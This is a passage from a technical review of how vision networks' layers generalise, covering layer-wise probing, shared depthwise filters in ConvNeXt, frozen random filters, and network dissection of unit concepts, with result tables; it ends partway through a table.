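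Asano and colleagues conclude that one image can train the first few layers as well as millions of labeled images can. This seems too strong for the second layer. When they froze the first two layers and retrained the rest on ImageNet, the best single-image network reached 52.5% accuracy, compared with 42.6% for random filters and 59.4% for full supervision. In the 2014 experiment, by contrast, copying two layers from a network trained on the other half of ImageNet barely reduced accuracy.

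Training on a single image worked mostly because of the augmentations. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 with one drawing as the source image, the second layer scored 56.2% without augmentation, hardly more than the 55.5% for random weights. Rescaling alone raised the score to 69.3%, and all the augmentations together raised it to 72.3%, slightly above the 70.1% for a supervised network.

### The best layer in current models

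The self-supervised networks in the table peak at layer 3, even with all the images. Researchers have disagreed about whether the best layer still comes before the last in current models. Skean and colleagues reported in 2025 that intermediate layers were best only in autoregressive vision models, which learn to predict an image piece by piece. In other vision transformers, accuracy rose until the last layer.

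Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, noticed that this comparison used only ImageNet, which was part of the models' training data. They probed an ImageNet-trained ViT-Base on 11 other datasets. The last layers did well on flowers and ordinary photographs, but did worse than intermediate layers on heavily corrupted images. After they fine-tuned the model on each dataset, accuracy rose towards the last layer in every case. So the late layers specialise in whatever the network last learned, and are not inherently worse. Accuracy also rises with depth in self-supervised networks tested on familiar data. *Seeing the Whole in the Parts in Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2025) reports that, for a network trained on ImageNet with BYOL, a method that uses no labels, ImageNet probe accuracy rises from 52.6% at layer 3 to 64.1% at layer 4 and 69.7%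 at the end.

A much larger study, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It ran nearly 90,000 probes on 15 vision transformers and 18 datasets. It probed the residual stream after each layer and seven places inside each layer, including the MLP units. The table shows the accuracy at the end of the last layer and, in brackets, how much higher it is at the best place in the network. All four models in the table have 307 million parameters.

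| Model | Training | CIFAR-10 photographs | Quickdraw sketches | Average of 18 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Labels | 94.9 (+1.2) | 43.5 (+4.1) | 66.0 (+4.4) |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 99.0 (+0.1) | 59.6 (+8.4) | 78.0 (+2.4) |
| DINOv3 | Self-supervised | 98.8 (+0.1) | 61.0 (+7.0) | 79.8 (+1.7) |
| AIMv2 | Autoregressive, images and text | 98.1 (+0.3) | 60.7 (+6.9) | 79.4 (+1.8) |

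These gains are upper limits, because the researchers chose the best place to probe after seeing the test scores. The gains also don't come from depth alone. Across all 15 models, choosing the best layer of the residual stream recovered 32% of the possible gain on average. Probing the last layer's MLP units recovered 42%, and choosing the best layer of MLP units recovered 78%. The last layer's MLP units were the best place to probe more often than any other. So whether the last layer seems too specific depends partly on which part of it one probes.

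The depth of the probe mattered more as the images became less familiar. For probes trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested on corrupted ones, the best layer moved earlier as the corruption became more severe. Probing somewhere other than the usual place helped less in model families that had seen more training data. It removed 15.7% of the errors for ViT but 7.6% for DINOv3, which had processed about 15 times as many image patches. This may be because more training data leaves fewer images unfamiliar, though the families also differ in other ways.

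Earlier layers can also work better for a new task on ordinary photographs, so unfamiliar images can't be the whole explanation. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 50-layer transformer to match images and videos with captions. Its best layer was 32 for tracking objects through a video, around 40 for detecting objects and estimating depth, and 47 for answering questions about images. When they fine-tuned the network with a frozen language model attached, using layer 47 instead of layer 50 raised the average score on documents and charts from 56.6 to 65.9.

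They traced the tracking result to a change in attention. Up to layer 32, each patch attends mostly to its surroundings. At layer 33, a few background patches become "global tokens" that every patch attends to, and the network uses them to gather information about the whole image. The tracking test matches patches between frames directly, without further training, so it can't use global tokens. Tasks that depend more on meaning still improve after layer 33.

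Which layers work best also depends on how the model was trained. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) describes a method that selects several layers for each task. The method selected middle-to-late layers in DeiT, which is trained partly to imitate another network, and later layers in a ViT trained only on labels. Training time can matter too. In *Growing to See* (2026), adding layers during training gave a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden patches, much better intermediate layers after 50,000 steps. Most of that advantage was gone after 500,000 steps.

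The best layer for transfer is usually the last or close to it on familiar data, but it often still lies before the last when the images or the task differ from those in training.

### General features and shared features

A feature is general if it is useful for another task, and shared if another model learns it independently. The literature often treats the two as the same. Yosinski and colleagues called first-layer features general because they appear in so many networks, before testing whether they transfer. *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations* (2018) goes further and measures generality with SVCCA, which compares networks at the level of subspaces, though it checks the results against transfer experiments.

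Features can be general even if different networks don't share them. In the first layers that Asano and colleagues trained on a single image, BiGAN learned many edge detectors, while DeepCluster learned many similar-looking spots. With the same photograph, their probe scores were nearly equal, at 20.4% and 20.7%. The filters were compared by eye, so the two layers might still agree at the subspace level. In the rotated layer described earlier, the single units don't match those of the original layer, but a linear classifier can undo the rotation and use either version equally well.

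The opposite case, shared but not general, occurs in an idealised form of neural collapse. As Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) describe it in *Tracing Representation Progression*, late in training a classifier's last-layer features become nearly identical within each class, while the classes move as far apart as possible. If the collapse is complete and there are $C$ classes, the cosine similarity of two images is

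$$\cos(h_i, h_j) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if they have the same label} \\ -\dfrac{1}{C-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose all images in a class had identical features and the classes were equally far apart. With three classes, dog, cat and car, the cosine similarity between two images' centered features would be 1 within a class and −0.5 between classes. These values depend only on the labels, so two networks with different architectures and starting weights would give the same similarities, and with equally many images per class their linear CKA would be 1. But no classifier could use these features to tell puppies from adult dogs, because every dog would have the same ones.

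Real networks only approach this limit, but it shows why poor transfer from deep layers is not evidence that separately trained networks learn different features there. In the 2014 experiment, the A and B networks were trained on different classes, so the drop at layer 7 doesn't show how closely two networks trained on the *same* classes would match. Global tokens are a less extreme example. According to Bolya and colleagues, they appear in all modern vision transformers above roughly 300 million parameters but don't help match patches between video frames.

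## Do deep convolutional layers reuse the same spatial filters?

The 2014 transfer experiment moved whole layers from one network to another. A convolutional layer combines values from neighbouring positions and mixes channels in a single step, so the experiment could not test these two operations separately. Some newer networks perform them in separate steps, so researchers can check whether each operation becomes specialised with depth.

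### Splitting a layer in two

In an ordinary convolutional layer, each pair of an input channel $j$ and an output channel $i$ has its own small filter $K_{ij}$:

$$Y_i = \sum_j K_{ij} * X_j$$

Here $X_j$ is the activation map of input channel $j$, and $*$ stands for convolution. A depthwise separable layer has just one filter per input channel. It first applies these filters (the depthwise convolution) and then adds up the filtered maps, with a single weight for each pair of channels (the pointwise convolution):

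$$Y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,(K_j * X_j)$$

With $C$ input and $C$ output channels and $k$-by-$k$ filters, the number of weights falls from $k^2C^2$ to $k^2C + C^2$. For 384 channels and 7-by-7 filters, it falls from about 7.2 million to 166,000.

ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network that borrows much of its design from vision transformers, uses this split. Each block applies a 7-by-7 depthwise filter to each channel, then an MLP to each position separately. The Tiny version has 18 blocks with 6,624 depthwise filters in total, which hold about 325,000 of the network's 28 million weights. Most of the other weights mix channels. Within the blocks, only the depthwise filters combine neighbouring positions. Outside the blocks, the layers that cut the image into patches and shrink the maps between stages also do this.

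A depthwise filter is a grid of 49 numbers, so people can view even the last block's filters as images. Each image shows how the filter combines positions, but not what its input channel responds to.

### A few recurring patterns

Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, collected more than a million trained filters in each of two sizes, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7. They subtracted each filter's mean, scaled the filter to unit length, and trained an autoencoder to compress it into a single number between 0 and 1 and then reconstruct it. Decoding 500 evenly spaced numbers produced a spectrum of filters in which the same few patterns filled long stretches, which the researchers labelled by hand.

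Many of the patterns resemble a difference of Gaussians (DoG), a narrow bell minus a wider one:

$$\mathrm{DoG}(x,y) = \frac{e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma_1^2}}{2\pi\sigma_1^2} - \frac{e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma_2^2}}{2\pi\sigma_2^2}, \qquad \sigma_1 < \sigma_2$$

Some filters have a positive centre with a negative surround. Others look like the negative of this pattern or its derivatives. A first derivative is positive on one side and negative on the other, so it responds to edges. Some filters are crosses, which have no established formula.

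The method counted a 7-by-7 filter as classified if its cosine dissimilarity to the nearest decoded pattern was below 0.3, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.7. It classified 97.3% of the filters in ConvNeXtV2 Tiny, an updated ConvNeXt, and 95.2% in the original ConvNeXt Tiny. The share was only 82.1% in the largest ConvNeXtV2 trained on the standard ImageNet, so the reported figure of over 95% doesn't hold for the whole ConvNeXt family. Among other designs, it was 80.7% for HorNet Tiny and 56.6% for a ConvMixer.

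The rule is fairly loose, since a correlation of 0.7 leaves half of a filter's variance unexplained. But a filter of pure noise would almost never pass, because the correlation between a random 7-by-7 filter and a fixed pattern has a standard deviation of about 0.14.

The same patterns appear at every depth, but in different proportions. In ConvNeXtV2, DoG-like filters dominate the early layers, and crosses make up almost all of the common patterns in the last layer. Filters from ordinary convolutional networks such as VGG and ResNet showed no visible structure.

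### Moving frozen filters between networks

Filters with similar shapes aren't necessarily interchangeable between networks. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether networks can exchange filters. They hypothesise that general sets of filters exist for visual data, and that depthwise filters tend towards them whatever the dataset, task or architecture.

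Researchers trained a ConvNeXt Tiny on the man-made classes of ImageNet, copied its depthwise filters into a new network, froze them, and trained all the other weights on the natural classes. Accuracy didn't fall, no matter how many layers of filters they copied.

| Depthwise filters in the new network | Accuracy on natural classes |
|---|---|
| Trained on the natural classes | 86.9% |
| Copied from the man-made network | 86.9% |
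| Copied, then shuffled across layers | 86.2% |
| Copied from the first three layers only and repeated | 86.9% |

The last two rows are controls. Their results could mean that deep filters are as general as early ones, or that the rest of the network can adapt to almost any reasonable set of filters.

The researchers then trained a smaller model, ConvNeXt Femto, on six datasets of food, sketches, pets, flowers and everyday objects, and transferred filters between every pair of datasets. They also transferred in filters trained on ImageNet. A network that starts with trained filters has an advantage over one that starts from scratch, so they used a network with frozen filters from an earlier run on the *same* dataset as the baseline.

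Filters learned from larger datasets generally worked better, even when the images had little in common. Baseline accuracy on the pet photographs was 52.4%. Filters learned from sketches raised it by 11.5 points, and filters learned from food raised it by 9.5 points. Filters learned from only about 2,000 flower images lowered it by 7.2 points. The amount of training data seems to matter more than the subject, probably because filters trained on few images are noisier.

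The pet results are weaker evidence of universality than they look. Ordinary training on that dataset reached only 36.3%, and reusing the network's own filters added 16 points. With only 3,680 training images, almost any source of cleaner filters might help. The food dataset, with 75,000 training images, is a stricter test. On it, ImageNet filters were within 0.3 points of the baseline, sketch filters lost 1.2 points and pet filters lost 9.1.

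Filters also worked across architectures. When filters from a HorNet trained on food were copied into a ConvNeXt trained on pets, the ConvNeXt beat the pet baseline by 3.1 points. This happened even though HorNet's blocks differ substantially from ConvNeXt's and the filters were copied regardless of which layer they came from.

### Eight filters

In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025), Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues looked for the smallest set that would do. They decoded 50 candidates from an autoencoder and replaced every trained filter $f$ with the best-fitting version of one candidate $g$, scaled and shifted by a constant:

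$$f \approx a\,g + b, \qquad a = g^\top f, \quad b = \bar f$$

where $g$ has zero mean and unit length, and $\bar f$ is the mean of the trained filter's weights. They then removed candidates one at a time, always dropping the one whose loss hurt ConvNeXtV2 Tiny least. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about eight were left. After a second search among close variants of the best ten, they settled on eight filters.

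Four of these filters take differences between neighbouring pixels. Two resemble first derivatives of a Gaussian, one horizontal and one vertical. Of the last two, one resembles a difference of Gaussians (DoG) and the other a plain Gaussian.

Replacing all 6,624 filters of ConvNeXtV2 Tiny with versions of these eight, without retraining, lowered its accuracy from 83.0% to 76.7%. Using ten evenly spaced candidates instead gave 1.0%, and eight random filters gave 0.1%, which is chance. The eight filters came from ConvNeXtV2 Tiny, but they also worked in HorNet Tiny, where accuracy fell from 82.3% to 76.0%.

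The researchers then trained networks from scratch with the eight patterns frozen. Each filter could learn only its added constant $b$. It did not need to learn the scale $a$, because the pointwise weights can absorb it.

| Network | Depthwise filters | Learned filters | Eight frozen patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 Pico | 2,944 | 79.7% | 80.2% |
| ConvNeXtV2 Tiny | 6,624 | 82.5% | 82.7% |
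| ConvNeXtV2 Large | 27,072 | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| HorNet Tiny | 11,488 | 82.3% | 81.8% |

Eight patterns are therefore enough for competitive accuracy on ImageNet, but the random-filter test above doesn't show whether they are necessary. That test put random filters into finished networks, whose other weights had adapted to the original filters. A fair control would train a network around random filters from the start.

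### Random and hand-designed filters

In *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025) ran that control on ResNets with separable convolutions and on ConvMixers. Networks that learned only the channel mixing, over frozen random spatial filters, were nearly as accurate as fully trained ones on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while networks that learned only the spatial filters did far worse. The random filters did have to vary, though. Accuracy dropped a lot when every channel reused the same nine random filters, and collapsed when the filters did no spatial mixing. With so few filters, their shapes apparently matter, which counts in favour of the chosen eight filters.

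Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, explain why random filters can work. If several filters act on the same input, a pointwise layer that adds up their outputs is equivalent to a new filter:

$$\sum_j w_j\,(K_j * X) = \Big(\sum_j w_j K_j\Big) * X$$

Nine independent random filters can be combined to make any 3-by-3 filter, while a 7-by-7 filter needs 49. On ImageNet, freezing random spatial filters lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 8.2 points in networks with a pointwise layer after each spatial one, and by 35.3 points in ResNet-18, which has no such layers. Adding enough pointwise layers to a variant of ResNet-18 nearly closed the gap, with accuracy of 72.5% for frozen random filters and 72.6% for the ordinary network.

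The equation doesn't hold exactly for depthwise layers, where each filter acts on a different channel. A pointwise layer can build new filters from these only to the extent that several channels have similar maps.

The most informative control for ConvNeXt comes from Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022), in *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*. They used both ordinary random filters, whose weights are independent, and filters drawn from a simple hand-built distribution. In that distribution, neighbouring weights tend to be similar, weights near the centre vary most, and filters in deeper layers are more spread out. The table gives ImageNet accuracy after 50 epochs (passes through the training set).

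| Network | Learned filters | Frozen, independent weights | Frozen, structured random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 76.0% | 64.2% | 75.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Atto | 70.0% | 51.4% | 64.5% |
| ConvMixer-1024/32 | 72.2% | 64.9% | 73.1% |

ConvNeXt-Tiny lost 12 points with independent random weights but less than one with structured ones, so most of what its spatial filters contribute is quite generic. The learned column slightly understates the value of learning, because networks that started with structured filters and kept training them did even better, reaching 77.1% for ConvNeXt-Tiny. In the small ConvNeXt-Atto, frozen structured filters were still more than five points behind learned ones.

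Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, replaced the eight learned patterns with idealised ones from scale-space theory, which studies images at different degrees of blur. Accuracy on ImageNet was almost as good. Their measurements also support the comparison with Gaussian derivatives. The first derivative of a Gaussian should have twice as much spatial variance across the edge as along it, and the two corresponding learned filters had ratios of 2.08 and 2.05. Before ConvNeXt, Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues (2018), in *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning*, had matched AlexNet's ImageNet accuracy with fixed wavelet filters followed by learned pointwise convolutions.

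### What shared filters leave open

Units in a vision network can share spatial filters and still detect different features, as a single ConvNeXt block shows. In the last stage of ConvNeXt-Tiny, each block has 768 channels, with one depthwise filter per channel. Every unit in the MLP that follows receives all 768 filtered maps, so the units all share the same spatial filters. A unit that responds to dogs differs from one that responds to cars only in its channel weights.

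The same filter can also contribute to different features. Suppose a horizontal derivative filter is applied to a channel that responds to fur. Its output marks the left and right borders of furry regions. If the same 49 weights are applied to a channel that responds to text, the output marks the sides of a text block. Two networks could therefore have identical depthwise filters but no deep features in common.

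Babaiee and colleagues also tried the reverse transfer, freezing the pointwise weights and training everything else, to see whether the channel mixing is general. In the self-copy control, a network with its own pointwise weights frozen reached only 63.6% on the food dataset, against 87.6% for ordinary training. They suggest that co-adaptation between layers made the networks hard to train. Since even weights from the same task did badly, the experiment can't show how specialised channel mixing is.

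### Comparing channel weights directly

Guth and Ménard avoided the retraining problem by comparing weights directly. They began with the spatial part of ordinary VGG layers, treating the grid of weights between each pair of channels as one sample and computing the principal components. From the second layer on, the leading components were nearly the same at every depth. These components also recurred across filter widths of 3, 5 and 7 pixels, across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and even in networks trained on random labels. Ordinary convolutions therefore have common spatial structure too, although it is hard to see in individual filters. Some of this agreement may be unsurprising, since many collections of smooth filters centred on the same point would have similar leading components.

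They then built a VGG with fixed spatial filters. Each channel passes through ten frozen filters and then a ReLU. The filters are the first five components and their negatives. Only the pointwise weights that follow are trained. This network recovered most of the original accuracy.

Comparing those pointwise weights across networks requires an alignment step, because they act on channels that differ from one network to the next. Let $\phi(x)$ and $\phi'(x)$ be the activations of the same layer in two networks for image $x$. The method finds the rotation or reflection $A$ that brings them closest together:

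$$\min_{A^\top A = I}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert A\phi(x) - \phi'(x)\rVert^2$$

A unit in the next layer with weights $w$ computes $w^\top\phi(x)$. If the alignment is perfect, a unit in the other network computes the same value when its weights are $w' = Aw$, because $(Aw)^\top(A\phi) = w^\top\phi$. In the earlier example of a layer rotated by 45 degrees, weights of (1, 0) in the first network correspond to (0.71, −0.71) in the second, and the two match once the rotation is undone.

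Guth and Ménard didn't look for matching units. They compared the covariance matrices of all the aligned weights in a layer, $C_1$ and $C_2$, after removing the part that random initial weights would produce:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\lVert C_1^{1/2}C_2^{1/2}\rVert_1}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,C_1\ \mathrm{tr}\,C_2}}$$

The norm in the numerator is the sum of the singular values. Rescaling sets the result to 0 for a random rotation of $C_1$ and to 1 for a fresh sample of units with the same covariance.

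Networks trained on different sets of natural images had similar channel covariances over a range of layers, even when the sets shared no classes, but the similarity gradually faded in the deeper layers. It also depended on the task. A network trained on ImageNet's true labels and one trained on random labels had a similarity of only about 0.2, while networks trained on two different sets of random labels matched closely up to the fifth layer. All these networks had identical spatial filters by design, so the differences must lie in how they mix channels.

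Poor alignment could explain some of the fading, because the method assumes that two layers differ only by a rotation or reflection. If they differ in other ways, the weights that follow will look different as well.

### Does this contradict specialisation with depth?

The depthwise transfers copy only the spatial filters, whereas the 2014 experiment copied the spatial filters and channel mixing together. Depthwise filters make up about 1% of ConvNeXt Tiny's weights, so even when all of them are copied, the network can still specialise through the other 99%. The fading similarity in VGG suggests that channel mixing becomes more specific to the data.

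One result from Babaiee and colleagues bears directly on the older claim. They copied all 49 convolutional layers of a ResNet-50, including the channel mixing, from the man-made classes to the natural ones, and the network kept 92.5% of its original accuracy. Only the final classifier was left to train, so broken co-adaptation can explain little of the lost accuracy, most of which probably reflects specificity. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 kept much less, close to what the 2014 network kept. They also have skip connections, so skip connections alone can't explain ResNet-50's advantage. How specialised the deep layers seem depends heavily on network size, and in a large network most of what they compute can still be useful for very different classes.

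## What does network dissection show when models are compared?

Guth and Ménard's comparison shows how similar the weights of two layers are, but not what the units respond to. Finding that out by hand is slow, so Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated it by comparing each unit's activation map with photographs whose pixels were already labeled. The labels are the same for every network, so the method can also compare networks.

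### From activation maps to labels

The photographs come from a collection called Broden, which merges five earlier datasets. It has 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts, including 584 objects, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures and 11 colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

The method runs every image through the network and finds, for each unit $k$, the threshold $T_k$ that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions. Deep activation maps are coarse, so the method enlarges each map to the size of the image and keeps the region above the threshold, $M_k(x)$. It then compares this region with $L_c(x)$, the pixels labelled with concept $c$, by dividing the area they share by the area they cover together. This is the intersection over union (IoU):

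$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums leave out images with no labels in the same category as $c$. A unit counts as a detector for its best-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04. Several units can detect the same concept, so Bau and colleagues counted both the detector units and the distinct concepts in a layer.

Suppose the dataset had 10 million pixels, 100,000 of them labelled "car". The unit's region covers 0.5% of the pixels, or 50,000. If 20,000 of these lie on cars, the union has 50,000 + 100,000 − 20,000 = 130,000 pixels and the IoU is about 0.15. The unit counts as a car detector, even though it misses 80% of the car pixels and 60% of its region lies elsewhere.

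A region placed at random would have about 500 pixels on cars and an IoU of 0.003. A unit needs about 5,800 pixels on cars to pass the cut-off, so it can pass with nearly 90% of its region off the cars. Because the region's size is fixed, no unit can pass for a concept that covers more than about 12.5% of the pixels, since even a region entirely inside that concept scores below 0.04. Bau and colleagues report that moving the cut-off changes how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank.

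### Is a "detector" any good at detecting?

A unit with a low IoU can still carry a useful signal. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, dissected a VGG-16 trained to classify scenes. One unit had an IoU of 0.09 for aeroplanes, which were not among the training labels. On ImageNet photographs, a threshold on this unit separated two aeroplane classes from all the others with 85.6% balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on aeroplanes and on everything else).

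Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, object to calling such units detectors. They found that 59 of the 60 images that most activated one AlexNet unit showed monarch butterflies. But those 59 were only 5% of the dataset's 1,241 monarch images, and another 72 did not activate the unit at all. The units with the highest dissection scores for buses in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) and VGG-16 were no more selective.

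Both sides can be right because any one class is rare. Suppose the aeroplane unit correctly classifies 85.6% of aeroplane pictures and 85.6% of other pictures. Given one picture from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it would label about two aeroplanes and 144 other things as aeroplanes. The unit would do far better than chance but still be a poor aeroplane detector.

The network does rely on these units, though. The four units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer that mattered most for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. When Bau and colleagues set them to zero, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the top 20 units lowered it to 53.5%, but accuracy over all 365 scene types fell by less than a percentage point.

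### From colours to objects

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the original study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also asked people to describe the units of an AlexNet trained on scenes. The table shows how many units had descriptions that other people accepted.

| Layer | Units | Accepted | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
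|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

Object units make up 2% of the first layer and 45% of the fifth. The automatic labels are also more trustworthy in deep layers. For the units in the table, people accepted 37% of the automatic labels in the first layer and 71% in the fifth. They accepted 82% and 91% of human-written descriptions in the same layers.

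Other architectures trained on scenes show the same shift towards objects. In the VGG-16 from 2020, the last convolutional layer had units for 51 objects and 22 parts, while the layer two before it had units for 28 objects and 25 parts.

### Architecture and training images

Most comparisons between networks use the last convolutional layer, which has the most object detectors. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, by Zhou, Bau and Torralba, gives counts for two architectures, each trained once on objects from ImageNet and once on scenes from Places.

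| Network | Training images | Units in the layer | Units that detect objects | Distinct objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 256 | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 256 | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 2,048 | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet-152 | Places | 2,048 | 774 | 84 |

ResNet-152 detects the most distinct concepts when all kinds are counted, followed by DenseNet-161, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Bau and colleagues suggest that depth helps, but width matters too, and ResNet-152's last layer has eight times as many units as AlexNet's. When they widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units and simplified the layers after it, many more concepts appeared, while accuracy hardly changed. Widening it further to 2,048 units added few more concepts.

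Relative to layer size, AlexNet detects more distinct objects than ResNet-152 (16% against 4% of the number of units, when trained on Places), because ResNet-152 has about nine units for each object it detects and AlexNet has about two. VGG-16 has the highest ratio of distinct concepts to units when all kinds of concepts are counted. I therefore treat the ranking as a fact about whole layers, not as evidence that a typical ResNet unit is clearer.

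Training on scenes produces more object detectors than training on objects, probably because a scene contains several objects that help to identify it. Broden's vocabulary may also contribute, since much of the dataset comes from ADE20K, a dataset of labelled scenes. Dog detectors are the most common kind in both networks trained on ImageNet, while in the networks trained on Places, water detectors are the most common in AlexNet and aeroplane detectors in ResNet-152.

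When Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued its training on Places, 139 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer kept their concept. When they trained on Places first and then ImageNet, 135 units kept theirs. When a unit's concept changed, the new one often looked similar to the old one. One unit switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and others switched from dogs to horses and cows.

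### Self-supervised training and other conditions

The 2017 studies also covered about a dozen self-supervised networks, nearly all based on AlexNet. Their tasks included solving jigsaw puzzles made from images, predicting the sound that goes with a video frame, and colouring grey photographs. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and none detected as many concepts as the networks trained on labels. Some of what they detected fit their tasks. The colouring network received only grey images and had almost no colour detectors, while some units in the sound network detected people and cars, which are sources of sound.

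These results are about early self-supervised methods, so they don't show that training without labels generally leads to fewer object detectors. For instance, Zhou and colleagues found many object detectors in a ResNet-18 they trained to help write captions.

Batch normalisation considerably reduced the number of concepts in AlexNet. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the network rotate its layers more easily during training. Batch normalisation can't be a general obstacle, since ResNet-152 uses it and ranks first.

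### Mixing the units

The idea that rotation destroys detectors comes from the original study's best-known experiment. Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that random mixtures of units looked as meaningful as the units themselves. If so, there would be little point in labelling single units, because any other set of directions would be equally meaningful.

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the activations of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. The number of distinct concepts fell by 80%. Smaller rotations removed fewer concepts.

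The rotation loses no information, because the next layer's weights can undo it. Zhou and colleagues also checked whether training could find such weights. They froze AlexNet up to its last convolutional stage and retrained the layers above from random weights. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with rotated ones.

So the concepts line up with single units far more often than with random directions, and accuracy alone can't show this. Brown and colleagues found higher error rates, but they rotated layers *before* the activation function, so their results are consistent with this one.

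Random directions are easy to beat, however, and some other set of directions might match concepts better than the units do. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested this on a small scale by having the language model GPT-5.4 rate generated images from 1 to 4 for 100 randomly chosen units and 100 features from a sparse autoencoder. The units averaged 2.24, and the autoencoder's features did substantially better.

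### Why similar counts don't mean shared units

Two networks can have units for the same number of concepts without sharing any of those concepts. Even when both have a unit for the same concept, the two units may respond to different examples of it. The project page of *Network Dissection* shows dog units from three networks trained on scenes, with best scores of 0.216 in ResNet-152, 0.203 in GoogLeNet and 0.205 in VGG-16. These scores are close, but they don't measure whether the three units respond to the same dogs.

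In the car example above, two units could each be active on 20,000 car pixels and have an IoU of 0.15 with the car label. There are 100,000 car pixels, so the two sets of 20,000 need not overlap. One unit might respond to cars seen from the front and the other to cars seen from the side. Their activations could then be almost uncorrelated across images.

The opposite error is possible too. One GoogLeNet unit responds to both horses and dogs. If another network had nearly the same unit, network dissection could label one a horse detector and the other a dog detector because of a small difference in their scores.

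Bau and colleagues retrained AlexNet from different random weights and found similar numbers of concepts each time. Training therefore reliably produces about the same number of detectors, but units in separately trained networks may still match poorly one to one, as Brown and colleagues found. Testing whether units match requires comparing their activations on the same images, which needs no labels.

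### The limits of a fixed vocabulary

Dissection gives each unit the Broden label that fits it best, even if none fits well. The researchers who catalogued the units in InceptionV1's fifth layer saw many that looked like detectors for curves, boundaries or eyes but correlated only weakly with the concept dissection had assigned them. That concept was often an object that such an early layer could hardly detect. One unit labelled "cat" seems to respond to whiskers that point left.

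Errors like this inflate the number of object detectors in early layers, so the change from colours to objects may be sharper than the counts suggest. A network also scores lower when its units detect something that Broden has no label for.

For the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues replaced Broden's labels with a segmentation network that can label any photograph using a vocabulary of about 1,800 concepts. They also doubled each unit's region to 1% of positions, so the 2020 counts are not comparable with the earlier ones. The larger vocabulary is still fixed, and the segmentation network makes mistakes, with an average IoU of 23.4% on objects.

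Later methods do not use pixel labels. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) describes two that produce free-text descriptions of units. MILAN generates a description from the images that activate a unit most. DnD uses one model to describe these images and another to combine the descriptions. *LINE* (2026) labels units without any extra training and works on transformers as well as convolutional networks.

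CLIP-Dissect, from 2023, is a compromise that uses a long list of words. It relies on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to judge how well each word fits each image. It then scores word $c$ for unit $k$ by

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[p(c\mid B_k)\big] - \lambda \log p(c)$$

where $B_k$ stands for the images that activate the unit most. The first term is high if the word fits these images, and the second lowers the score of words that fit almost any image. Adding a word costs nothing, because nobody has to label pixels. The drawback is that the method ignores where in the image the unit is active, so it can't separate things that appear together in the top images.

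### Concepts in vision transformers

Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, applied CLIP-Dissect to four vision transformers that share an architecture of 12 layers with 768 MLP outputs each. They drew labels from a list of 20,000 common English words, but only 1,450 were used. Colours were the main category in the first layer of every model and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures were most common in early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants in late ones. A ResNet-50 showed the same order, with more textures in its middle layers.

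Transformers have no fixed receptive fields, so small receptive fields can't explain this order in them. The result is consistent with the feature visualisations by Ghiasi and colleagues.

The number of distinct concepts also grew, from fewer than 100 in early layers to about twice as many in late ones. In the first layer of the supervised model, 19 units had the label "green". Late labels usually appeared only once or twice. The four models differed mainly in the middle and late layers:

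| Model | Training | What stood out |
|---|---|---|
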